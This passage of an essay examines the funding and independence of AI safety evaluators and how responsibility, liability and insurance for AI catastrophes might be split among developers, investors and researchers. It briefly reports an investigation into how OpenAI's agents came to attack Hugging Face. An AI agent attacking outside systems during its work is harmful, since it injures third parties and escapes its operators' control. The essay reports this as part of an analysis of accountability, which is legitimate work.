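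Accounts differ on whether METR also takes money from Coefficient. Habryka wrote in 2024 that METR had been avoiding Coefficient's money to limit conflicts of interest. Two years later, a reader of Muehlhauser's post said that Coefficient had funded almost every organisation in a group of five that included METR and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Coefficient had made most of the grants the previous year.

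Habryka noticed that when METR and a related group turned down Open Philanthropy's money as a precaution, they took a large share of what other donors had to give. This left less for everyone else, who then depended more on Open Philanthropy. An evaluator that makes itself more independent can therefore make the rest of the field less independent.

METR also needs the companies' cooperation. Developers let it test models before release voluntarily, and no law requires them to. An evaluator that publishes damaging results might lose access to the next model, so it has a reason for restraint even if no developer pays it. This problem would remain if METR had more donors, but a legal right of access would solve it.

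SaferAI bases its grades mostly on what companies publish, so it depends less on access that they could withdraw. However, *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that SaferAI's main funder is Tallinn, an Anthropic investor, and that an Anthropic researcher sits on its advisory board and has commented on its rating method. The newsletter found no published conflict-of-interest policy.

Anthropic consistently ranks first in SaferAI's ratings. Bias from these ties could explain that, but so could Anthropic managing risk better than its rivals. SaferAI has repeatedly cut Anthropic's score, so it probably doesn't simply rate companies to suit its funder's investment. It could still have a milder bias, because a stricter rater might have cut the score further. An organisation without these ties could check for bias by applying the same published method to the same companies.

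FAR.AI, a safety research group, announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) that it had raised over $30 million in commitments in 2025. The donors included Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and a fund supported by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that AI developers set up. Having several donors would make it easier for FAR.AI than for many groups to survive the loss of one. But some of the money comes indirectly from the companies whose models it studies, and several of the other donors belong to the same social and professional networks.

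Redwood is more exposed. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, citing a tax filing, reports that Redwood spent $2.9 million in 2024 and took in only $22,060. It still had $6.5 million in assets, and nonprofits often record a multi-year grant as income in the year they receive it, so the low income doesn't mean that Redwood was close to ruin. Coefficient's new funding is more than $35 million a year, about twelve times what Redwood spent in 2024. If Redwood hires enough people to use it all, no other current funder could easily replace Coefficient.

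So far Redwood's dependence doesn't seem to have made it timid about criticising companies. Its chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, helped investigate how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face, and Coefficient cites the investigation with approval. A harder test of Redwood's independence would be a finding that embarrassed Coefficient, such as evidence that a type of research Coefficient had funded for years didn't work.

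An Illinois law will require AI developers to undergo outside audits from 2028, which could give evaluators regular income besides donations. If the developers choose and pay their own auditors, as companies generally do for their financial accounts, the auditors will have a reason to keep the client happy. The experiments by Moore and colleagues suggest a fixed fee wouldn't remove the bias. Developers could instead pay into a common fund, and a public body could assign the auditors. The auditors would then have no client to please, although they might still try to please the public body.

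Coefficient may help start some of these auditing firms. A firm started with money from donors who fear AI might be too quick to find danger, while one that depends on developers' fees might be too quick to rule it out. It would help if two auditors with different funders examined the same model and published their results before seeing each other's.

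## Who is responsible for the risk: funders, firms and researchers

Suppose two auditors clear a model, the developer releases it, and criminals use it to shut down hospitals across a country. The auditors can say that the developer chose to release it. The developer can blame the criminals, its investors can say they had no voting rights, and the donors who helped to start the auditing firms can say they only wanted more auditing. All of this could be true, but the criminals needed the model, which would not have existed without the developer, its investors and its staff.

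People can be responsible for a harm in different senses. Someone is causally responsible if their actions helped cause it. They are morally responsible if they deserve blame for it, which also depends on what they knew and what else they could have done. They are legally responsible if a court can punish them or make them pay. An engineer who wrote a common piece of software may have helped cause the hospital attack without deserving blame. An investor who pressed for an early release may not be legally responsible, even if they deserve a lot of blame.

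In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson, writing about government officials, described the "problem of many hands", the difficulty of holding anyone responsible when many people contribute to one outcome. He thought citizens could still judge officials individually, by what they did and knew, instead of placing all the blame on the organisation or whoever ran it.

*Governing AI Agents* (2025) raises the same problem for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, because several parties develop and operate them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that harms are hard to trace to particular design choices, partly because developers don't publish everything about how they manage risk. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) lists parties that might share responsibility: the model maker, the cloud provider, the company that customised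 the agent and the user who gave it a task, but not the people who paid for the model.

### Who should answer for a disaster

The simplest view is that the firm alone should be responsible. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would make developers of the most advanced AI strictly liable, so they would have to pay for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. It exempts distributors, infrastructure providers, end users, universities and companies that build products on a model. It also voids any contract that makes someone else cover the developer's costs.

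Victims would then know whom to sue, and the defendant would be the company that knew most about the model and decided when to release it. Funders would still bear some of the cost, because a developer that expected large claims would be worth less. But this works only up to the amount the developer can pay. The bill would also probably exempt Amazon as an infrastructure provider if a Claude model caused a disaster, even if Amazon had pressed Anthropic to release it.

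In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin judge each contributor's responsibility by how bad the wrong was, how much her act contributed to it, and whether she acted freely and knew, or should have known, what she was contributing to. They also consider how far she shared the wrongdoer's purpose, but she can be complicit without sharing it.

This approach separates funders whom it would be unfair to treat alike. A venture capitalist who studied a developer's safety tests and bargained for a board seat would bear more responsibility than a nurse whose pension fund bought a few shares. But investors can be complicit only if the developer did something wrong, and it may have done nothing wrong if it took every reasonable precaution and a disaster still happened. The approach also gives funders a reason not to ask questions, unless the "should have known" test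 is strict.

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who wrote about clothing sweatshops, thought that everyone who takes part in a system that produces injustice shares a duty to change it, even if they are not to blame for it. People with more power over the system, or more to gain from it, have to do more. On this view, even though Amazon and Google have no voting rights in Anthropic, they would have a considerable duty to make it safer.

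Young's view also draws attention to who would bear the losses. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) warns that pension assets and public guarantees can pass the losses from AI investment to households while the gains stay concentrated. But a duty that everyone shares is easy to neglect. It leaves unclear how much an investor must do, and victims can't sue "the system". The philosopher Martha Nussbaum objected that people who ignore such a duty year after year surely become blameworthy.

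For compensation, the argument for holding the firm responsible is the most convincing, because injured people need a defendant they can find. But the people who decide and pay for what the firm does share the blame, since it does nothing without them. Young's view is most useful before any disaster, when there is nobody to blame yet and funders can still ask for changes.

### How much depended on one investor

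*Responsibility and Blame*, by the computer scientists Chockler and Halpern, gives a measure of causal responsibility when several parties contribute to an outcome. A party that didn't cause the outcome scores 0. Any other party scores 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before that party's choice decides the outcome.

Suppose a candidate wins a committee vote 11–0. No single voter could have changed the result. Five others would have had to switch sides, making the vote 6–5, before any one remaining supporter could have reversed it, so k is 5 and each voter scores 1/6. In a 6–5 vote, each of the winner's supporters would score 1. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, reports that the measure roughly matches how people allocate responsibility.

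Now suppose three investors all fund a project that ends in disaster.

| What the project needed | Other investors who must withdraw first (k) | Each investor's score |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the three | 2 | 1/3 |
| Any two | 1 | 1/2 |
| All three | 0 | 1 |

The scores needn't add up to 1. If the project needed all three investors, any one of them could have stopped it, so none can claim only a third of the responsibility. Likewise, if a developer's rules require three safety researchers to approve a release and all three do, each scores 1, even if she owns only a tiny part of the company.

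Chockler and Halpern treat blame separately, as the responsibility score a person should have expected given what they believed beforehand. In their example, only one member of a ten-person firing squad has live bullets, and none of the ten knows who it is. The one with live bullets scores 1 for responsibility and the others score 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

An investor's blame therefore depends on how dangerous he thought the project was. Suppose he backed the project that needed two of its three investors, and thought it had a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster. His degree of blame is 0.1 × 1/2, or 5 per cent. If his financial stake had made him complacent, so that he put the chance at 1 per cent, his blame would be only a tenth as large, at 0.5 per cent. Chockler and Halpern suggest avoiding this by using the probability he should have believed. That requires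 a judgement about what a reasonable investor would think about AI risk, and experts' estimates of that risk differ by much more than a factor of ten.

The measure leaves out intentions and alternatives, as Chockler and Halpern acknowledge. An investor who wanted a weapon gets the same score as one who wanted a medicine. The measure also doesn't account for the size of the contribution, so if a project needs both $10 billion from one investor and $1 million from another, each investor scores 1.

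Scoring parties by how many must withdraw to stop a project can also treat a powerful investor and two weaker ones as equals. Suppose three investors fund a project that the large one could finance alone and the two small ones could finance only together. Stopping it would require the large investor and either small one to withdraw, so all three score 1/2. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) points out that such scores ignore how many of these pairs each party belongs to. It uses the Shapley value, which is the share of all possible orders of withdrawal in which a given party's exit is the one that stops the project. The large investor's exit does so in four of the six orders, so it gets 2/3 and the small ones get 1/6 each.

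### "Someone else would have funded it"

Investors often defend a risky investment by saying that the company would have got the money anyway. Chockler and Halpern discuss a similar case, in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, and Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Chockler and Halpern give Suzy a degree of responsibility of 1/2 and Billy 0. An investor who beats a rival to a deal is in Suzy's position. The rival's offer reduces the investor's responsibility but doesn't remove it.

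Some investors are much easier to replace than others. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports that Anthropic's listing was six times oversubscribed, so one fund's refusal to buy would hardly have affected how much the company raised. OpenAI was cutting its fundraising target that same month, and an investor's refusal to put in several billion dollars might have mattered. Early backers are probably the hardest to replace, because few people want to finance a company with no product.

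Even an investor who is easy to replace has some effect. If she refuses to invest $1 billion and there is a 90 per cent chance that somebody else will supply it on the same terms, she reduces the company's expected funding by $100 million. Even if refusing would have done no good, that would not excuse her for investing, just as a getaway driver is not excused because other people would have driven the car.

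Donors should apply the same reasoning to grants they are proud of. If a harmful project would have found money elsewhere, a popular safety group might have too. A foundation that discounts its share of the harm by 90 per cent because other donors would have funded the project should discount its share of the good in the same way, but few foundations do this in their annual reports.

A researcher's responsibility depends on the job and on who would otherwise do it. Someone who turns down a post training larger models may only hand it to a slightly weaker candidate. A specialist whom the company can't replace for a year makes more difference, whether her work makes the model safer or only more powerful. Staff who leave can also tell others why, as Jacob Coxon did when he resigned from Anthropic. The company can't undo that warning, even though his replacement may do the same work.

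### "Better us than the reckless"

A bolder defence is that careful people should build or finance dangerous technology because careless people will otherwise do it. Altman made a version of this argument before OpenAI existed. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, Anthropic's prospectus suggests that the company is best placed to deal with the risk. Jaan Tallinn's investment in Anthropic and Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI are easiest to defend on the same grounds.

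The argument's assumptions are clearer with invented numbers. Suppose that if the careful company stays out, a careless one will build the first very powerful system, with a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. If the careful company enters, it has an even chance of building the system first, and the chance of catastrophe if it does is 6 per cent. If its rivals carry on as before, the overall risk falls to 8 per cent, the average of 6 and 10.

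But the careful company's entry may make its rivals hurry. If their risk rises to 12 per cent, the overall risk is 9 per cent, and entering still reduced it. If their risk rises to 15 per cent, the overall risk is 10.5 per cent, and the careful company has made the world more dangerous even though it is the safest developer. Its entry reduces the overall risk only if the rivals' risk stays below 14 per cent. Nobody can measure any of these figures, and the people who estimate them usually want to build the system.

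Courts are unlikely to hold a careful company liable for any extra risk it creates by pushing the frontier forward. The law professor Gabriel Weil wrote for LawAI that such advances could make the leading developers move faster and less carefully, but he thought it neither appropriate nor feasible to hold the first developer liable for the harm that followed. If careful companies do add to the risk in this way, their responsibility for the harm is probably moral rather than legal.

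Investors who use this defence have to show that they make the company more careful, since their money alone would help a reckless company just as much. An investor who bought non-voting shares and never asked about safety can't honestly claim to be better than a reckless one. A safety researcher has a better claim if managers act on her findings. If they don't, her main contribution may be to make the company look careful.

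The argument also needs a limit, because a careful developer that matches every shortcut its rivals take eventually becomes careless. Anthropic's original commitment to pause would have set that limit. The commitment that replaced it applies only while Anthropic is ahead, but the temptation to take shortcuts is greatest when Anthropic is behind.

### When a company can't pay

Under limited liability, shareholders can lose what they invested but don't have to pay the company's debts. If the company causes more harm than it can pay for, its victims normally can't collect the rest from its owners. However, *How to Count AIs* (2026) notes that limited liability "does not mean no liability" and that existing doctrines sometimes let courts make the owners pay.

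A company is judgment-proof if the harm it causes exceeds its assets. Lawfare explains that such a company has no financial reason to add more precautions, because its liability stops at what it can pay and the victims bear the rest. A company with $100 billion loses the same $100 billion whether a disaster costs $100 billion or $500 billion. Its shareholders gain nothing if it spends money to make the larger disaster less severe but still ruinous.

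Insurance could fill part of the gap, but Anthropic warned in its prospectus, quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*, that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", might have the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident. In October 2025, The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* reported that OpenAI had only about $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks and was considering using investors' money to cover lawsuits. Insurers have been withdrawing coverage since then. Bloomberg Law cites a review that found 2,369 generative AI exclusions in general liability policies across 49 American states by mid-2026.

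Anthropic could pay for some disasters, but a large enough one would leave it judgment-proof, or unable to pay the damages it owed. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) considers whether AI developers could pay about $20 billion, roughly the most that insurers could feasibly cover. Anthropic's $131 billion reserve is more than six times that amount. But it would not cover a pandemic like Covid-19, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025), more than 120 times the reserve.

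Victims might not get everything the company had left, either. *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts*, by the law professors Hansmann and Kraakman, explains that in an American bankruptcy, people with injury claims come after secured lenders and share what remains with ordinary creditors. Anthropic's ordinary creditors would include two of its largest shareholders, Google and Amazon, which it has promised $221 billion for computing. If Anthropic went bankrupt with $100 billion and those two claimed the full amount, victims with $500 billion in claims would get about $69 billion. The real figure should be higher, because Google and Amazon could rent the computers to someone else, which would reduce their claims.

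### Making shareholders pay in proportion

Today, if a company causes more harm than it can pay for, its shareholders lose at most the value of their shares. Hansmann and Kraakman argued in 1991 for a pro rata rule, under which shareholders would cover the rest in proportion to their stakes. If a company with assets of $100 billion caused $500 billion in harm, it would pay $100 billion, and a shareholder with 10 per cent would owe $40 billion of the remaining $400 billion.

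They chose this pro rata rule over joint and several liability, which lets victims collect the whole shortfall from any one owner. In their example, a hotel fire causes $200 million more damage than the company can pay for. A wealthy investor with a 5 per cent stake would owe $10 million under the pro rata rule, but could owe all $200 million under joint and several liability if the other owners had no money. Few people would buy shares in a large company if they faced that risk.

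If shareholders were liable for part of the harm a company caused, they would have a reason to demand precautions. The share price would fall if the company took reckless risks, and managers would notice the fall long before any disaster. Hansmann and Kraakman also think a business that can survive only by leaving its victims uncompensated may not be worth having.

To stop shareholders from selling as soon as they hear of a disaster, Hansmann and Kraakman would fix liability at the earliest of three dates: when victims file claims, when managers learn that claims are very likely, or when the company dissolves without a successor to take on its liabilities. Anyone who owned shares on that date would owe their part, even if they sold the shares afterwards.

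In November 2026, Amazon, with 14.7 per cent of Anthropic, would have been liable for about $59 billion of the $400 billion, and Google, with 13.7 per cent, for about $55 billion. Amazon's exposure would rise to about $95 billion if it converted all its notes into shares, so it would have a strong reason not to. Hansmann and Kraakman expected investors to disguise shares as loans, and thought courts could treat suspicious loans as shares.

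The seven co-founders control most votes but own only about a tenth of Anthropic, so together they would owe about $40 billion, less than either Amazon or Google. The Long-Term Benefit Trust would owe nothing, because its share has no claim on profits.

LoPucki's *Against Limited Liability* proposes making the people who control a company liable instead, whether or not they own shares. Victims could usually bring one lawsuit, whereas he thinks the pro rata rule would require thousands. At Anthropic, the founders and possibly the trustees would be liable. But the founders' fortunes are mostly in shares that a catastrophe would make worthless, and few sensible people would become unpaid or modestly paid trustees if they might owe billions. Neither rule would make both groups liable at Anthropic, because its structure separates the people who could prevent a disaster from the investors who could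 pay for the damage.

Other objections concern whether victims could collect. Janet Cooper Alexander argued that limits on state courts' power over distant shareholders would defeat unlimited shareholder liability unless Congress enacted it. Hansmann and Kraakman replied to her and another scholar in *A Procedural Focus on Unlimited Shareholder Liability*. Joseph Grundfest thought the shares would move to people whom American courts couldn't reach or who had no assets to seize. Victims could find it hard to collect from the foreign state funds that already own part of Anthropic and OpenAI.

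Critics have also called this a phantom problem, because companies rarely leave large numbers of victims unpaid. Hansmann and Kraakman respond with the example of asbestos, which had bankrupted eleven major companies by 1991. One of them, Johns-Manville, left a $1.7 billion trust fund that ran out after settling 25,000 of more than 140,000 claims. The remaining claims were worth an estimated $6 billion.

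Pension savers would also have a fair complaint. If the company in the example had been worth $1 trillion, each shareholder would lose their whole investment and owe another 40 cents for every dollar of it. Someone with $1,000 in the company through an index fund would owe $400 for decisions she never heard about. She could probably afford it, and the victims deserve even more sympathy, but few politicians would want to make her pay.

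And no liability rule can collect damages after human extinction.

### Charging for near misses

In *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil proposes making AI developers pay before a catastrophe happens. They would be strictly liable for some kinds of harm. If a developer caused a smaller incident that a court could still make it pay for, the court would add punitive damages for the related catastrophe that the incident showed to be possible. Developers would also have to buy insurance, and the required cover would increase with a model's dangerous abilities.

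For example, suppose a model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe that would cost $10 trillion. The expected harm is $100 million. The model also has a 1 per cent chance of causing a related but smaller accident that would cost $1 billion. To make the developer face the full $100 million in advance, a court would have to add $10 billion to the damages for the smaller accident, because the developer has only a 1 per cent chance of having to pay them. The total of $11 billion is enormous, but a company like Anthropic could pay it.

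If the smaller accident had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening, punitive damages would have to be $1 trillion, and the company would again be judgment-proof. Weil concedes that his plan works badly where catastrophes are likely to come without warning, and that it might encourage developers to prevent small accidents without doing much about large ones. He would therefore set high punitive damages only where the precautions that prevent the small accident would also make the catastrophe less likely.

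American courts would have to change a lot to do this. They award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct and have never based them on harm that didn't happen. Some critics think doing so might be unconstitutional. A jury would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, with help from experts each side had paid.

Compulsory insurance helps by bringing in a company that loses money if it underestimates the danger. Before training a risky model, a developer would have to persuade an insurer to cover it. But Anthropic has warned that the entire insurance industry might lack the capacity to do so, which is a problem for Weil. If so, requiring full cover would amount to banning the most dangerous models, which some people would welcome, while requiring only the cover that insurers sell would leave the worst outcomes uninsured.

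Legal scholars also disagree about strict liability itself. Ramakrishnan gives a qualified defence of the ordinary negligence rule, under which a developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, because the rule is general and flexible enough to cover new technology. Weil objects that victims would struggle to prove what the developer should have done, and that courts don't accept "don't build it" as an answer. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that strict liability could leave the public worse off if it raised the cost of insuring against injury by more than the added safety was worth.

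Another proposal, which Lawfare and Oxford Law Blogs both published, would make the other leading AI developers share any damages that the one that caused the harm couldn't pay. This would give developers a reason to watch each other, and they understand the technology better than an index fund does. Paying for a reckless competitor would be hard on a cautious developer, though the cautious developer could tell regulators what it knew before anything went wrong.

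### What international guidance asks of investors

Investors also have responsibilities that no court enforces. *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI* (2025) explains that the 2011 United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights expect companies to assess, reduce, monitor and report on the harm their business does to people. A company's responsibilities depend on whether it causes a harm, contributes to it, or is only directly linked to it through its operations. Guidance from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, applies the same distinctions to investors.

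| Investor's connection | Example | What the guidance expects |
|---|---|---|
| Causes the harm | A parent company orders its own AI laboratory to skip a test | Stop, and compensate the victims |
| Contributes to it | An investor makes funding conditional on a release date that leaves no time for tests | Stop contributing, press the developer to change, and help to compensate |
| Has a direct link | A fund owns a small stake and never interfered | Press the developer to change, but no duty to compensate |

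The OECD's 2017 guidance for institutional investors usually treats minority shareholders as directly linked to a company's harms, rather than as causing or contributing to them. Amazon's lack of a vote at Anthropic wouldn't excuse it from trying to reduce such harms, because it could apply pressure through its cloud contracts. If pressure fails, the investor should consider selling, although selling to a buyer who cares less about the harm may make it worse.

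Few AI investors seem to have adopted these standards. In 2023, Amnesty International USA and the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre used the UN principles to review leading venture capital firms and start-up accelerators that backed generative AI. Hardly any said publicly that they checked for human rights risks before investing. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) points out that the principles aren't legally binding, so companies can decide how far to follow them.

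Investors already investigate companies before they buy shares, and *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) argues that these checks could help to govern AI. Investors can demand information that outsiders never see, and a developer that wants their money has to provide it. But investors ordinarily check whether they might lose money, while the UN principles call for checking whether the company might hurt somebody. A fund that studies the risk of lawsuits will look into a faulty medical chatbot, but it has little reason to investigate a potential catastrophe, because it can lose no more than its stake however great the harm.

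Company filings have the same limitation. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study that compares company disclosures with 1,901 AI incidents, analyses a passage in which a company warns that its AI tools may harm human rights, privacy and employment. The company then lists lawsuits, reputational damage and attention from regulators as possible consequences, so harm to other people appears in the filing as a reason shareholders might lose money.

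### Whether disclosure helps

Many reformers want researchers and advisers to disclose who pays them, but Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore found in an experiment published in 2005 that disclosure can make advice worse. Volunteers guessed the value of the coins in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Other volunteers, who had examined the jar closely, advised them. Some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate, and others earned more if it was high.

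Advisers who gained from a high guess exaggerated, and they exaggerated more when they had to disclose their incentive. Guessers who were told about the incentive discounted the advice, but not by enough, and their guesses were less accurate than if they hadn't been told. Cain and colleagues suggested that some advisers felt free to exaggerate once they had given a warning, and that others exaggerated because they expected the guessers to discount their advice.

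Readers of an AI safety assessment may have the same trouble. Few will sufficiently discount a detailed technical report whose author would have declared almost any model safe. But the advisers in the experiment were strangers who would never meet the guessers again, whereas a safety researcher risks her reputation if she exaggerates.

Disclosure may also affect whether people accept a conflict of interest. In later experiments by Sunita Sah and Loewenstein, advisers who could turn down a conflict were more likely to do so if they would have to disclose it. A disclosure rule might therefore lead more evaluators to refuse developers' money, as METR does. It would help less with a developer's own safety staff, who can't avoid being paid by their employer. In their case, it would be better for someone without a stake in the company to make the final estimate.

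Researchers who study funding need disclosure even if ordinary readers use it badly. A public register of grants, with dates and amounts, would help these researchers more than a one-sentence disclosure at the end of a paper. It would also make it harder for a funder to later claim only a distant connection to a project it had supported for years.
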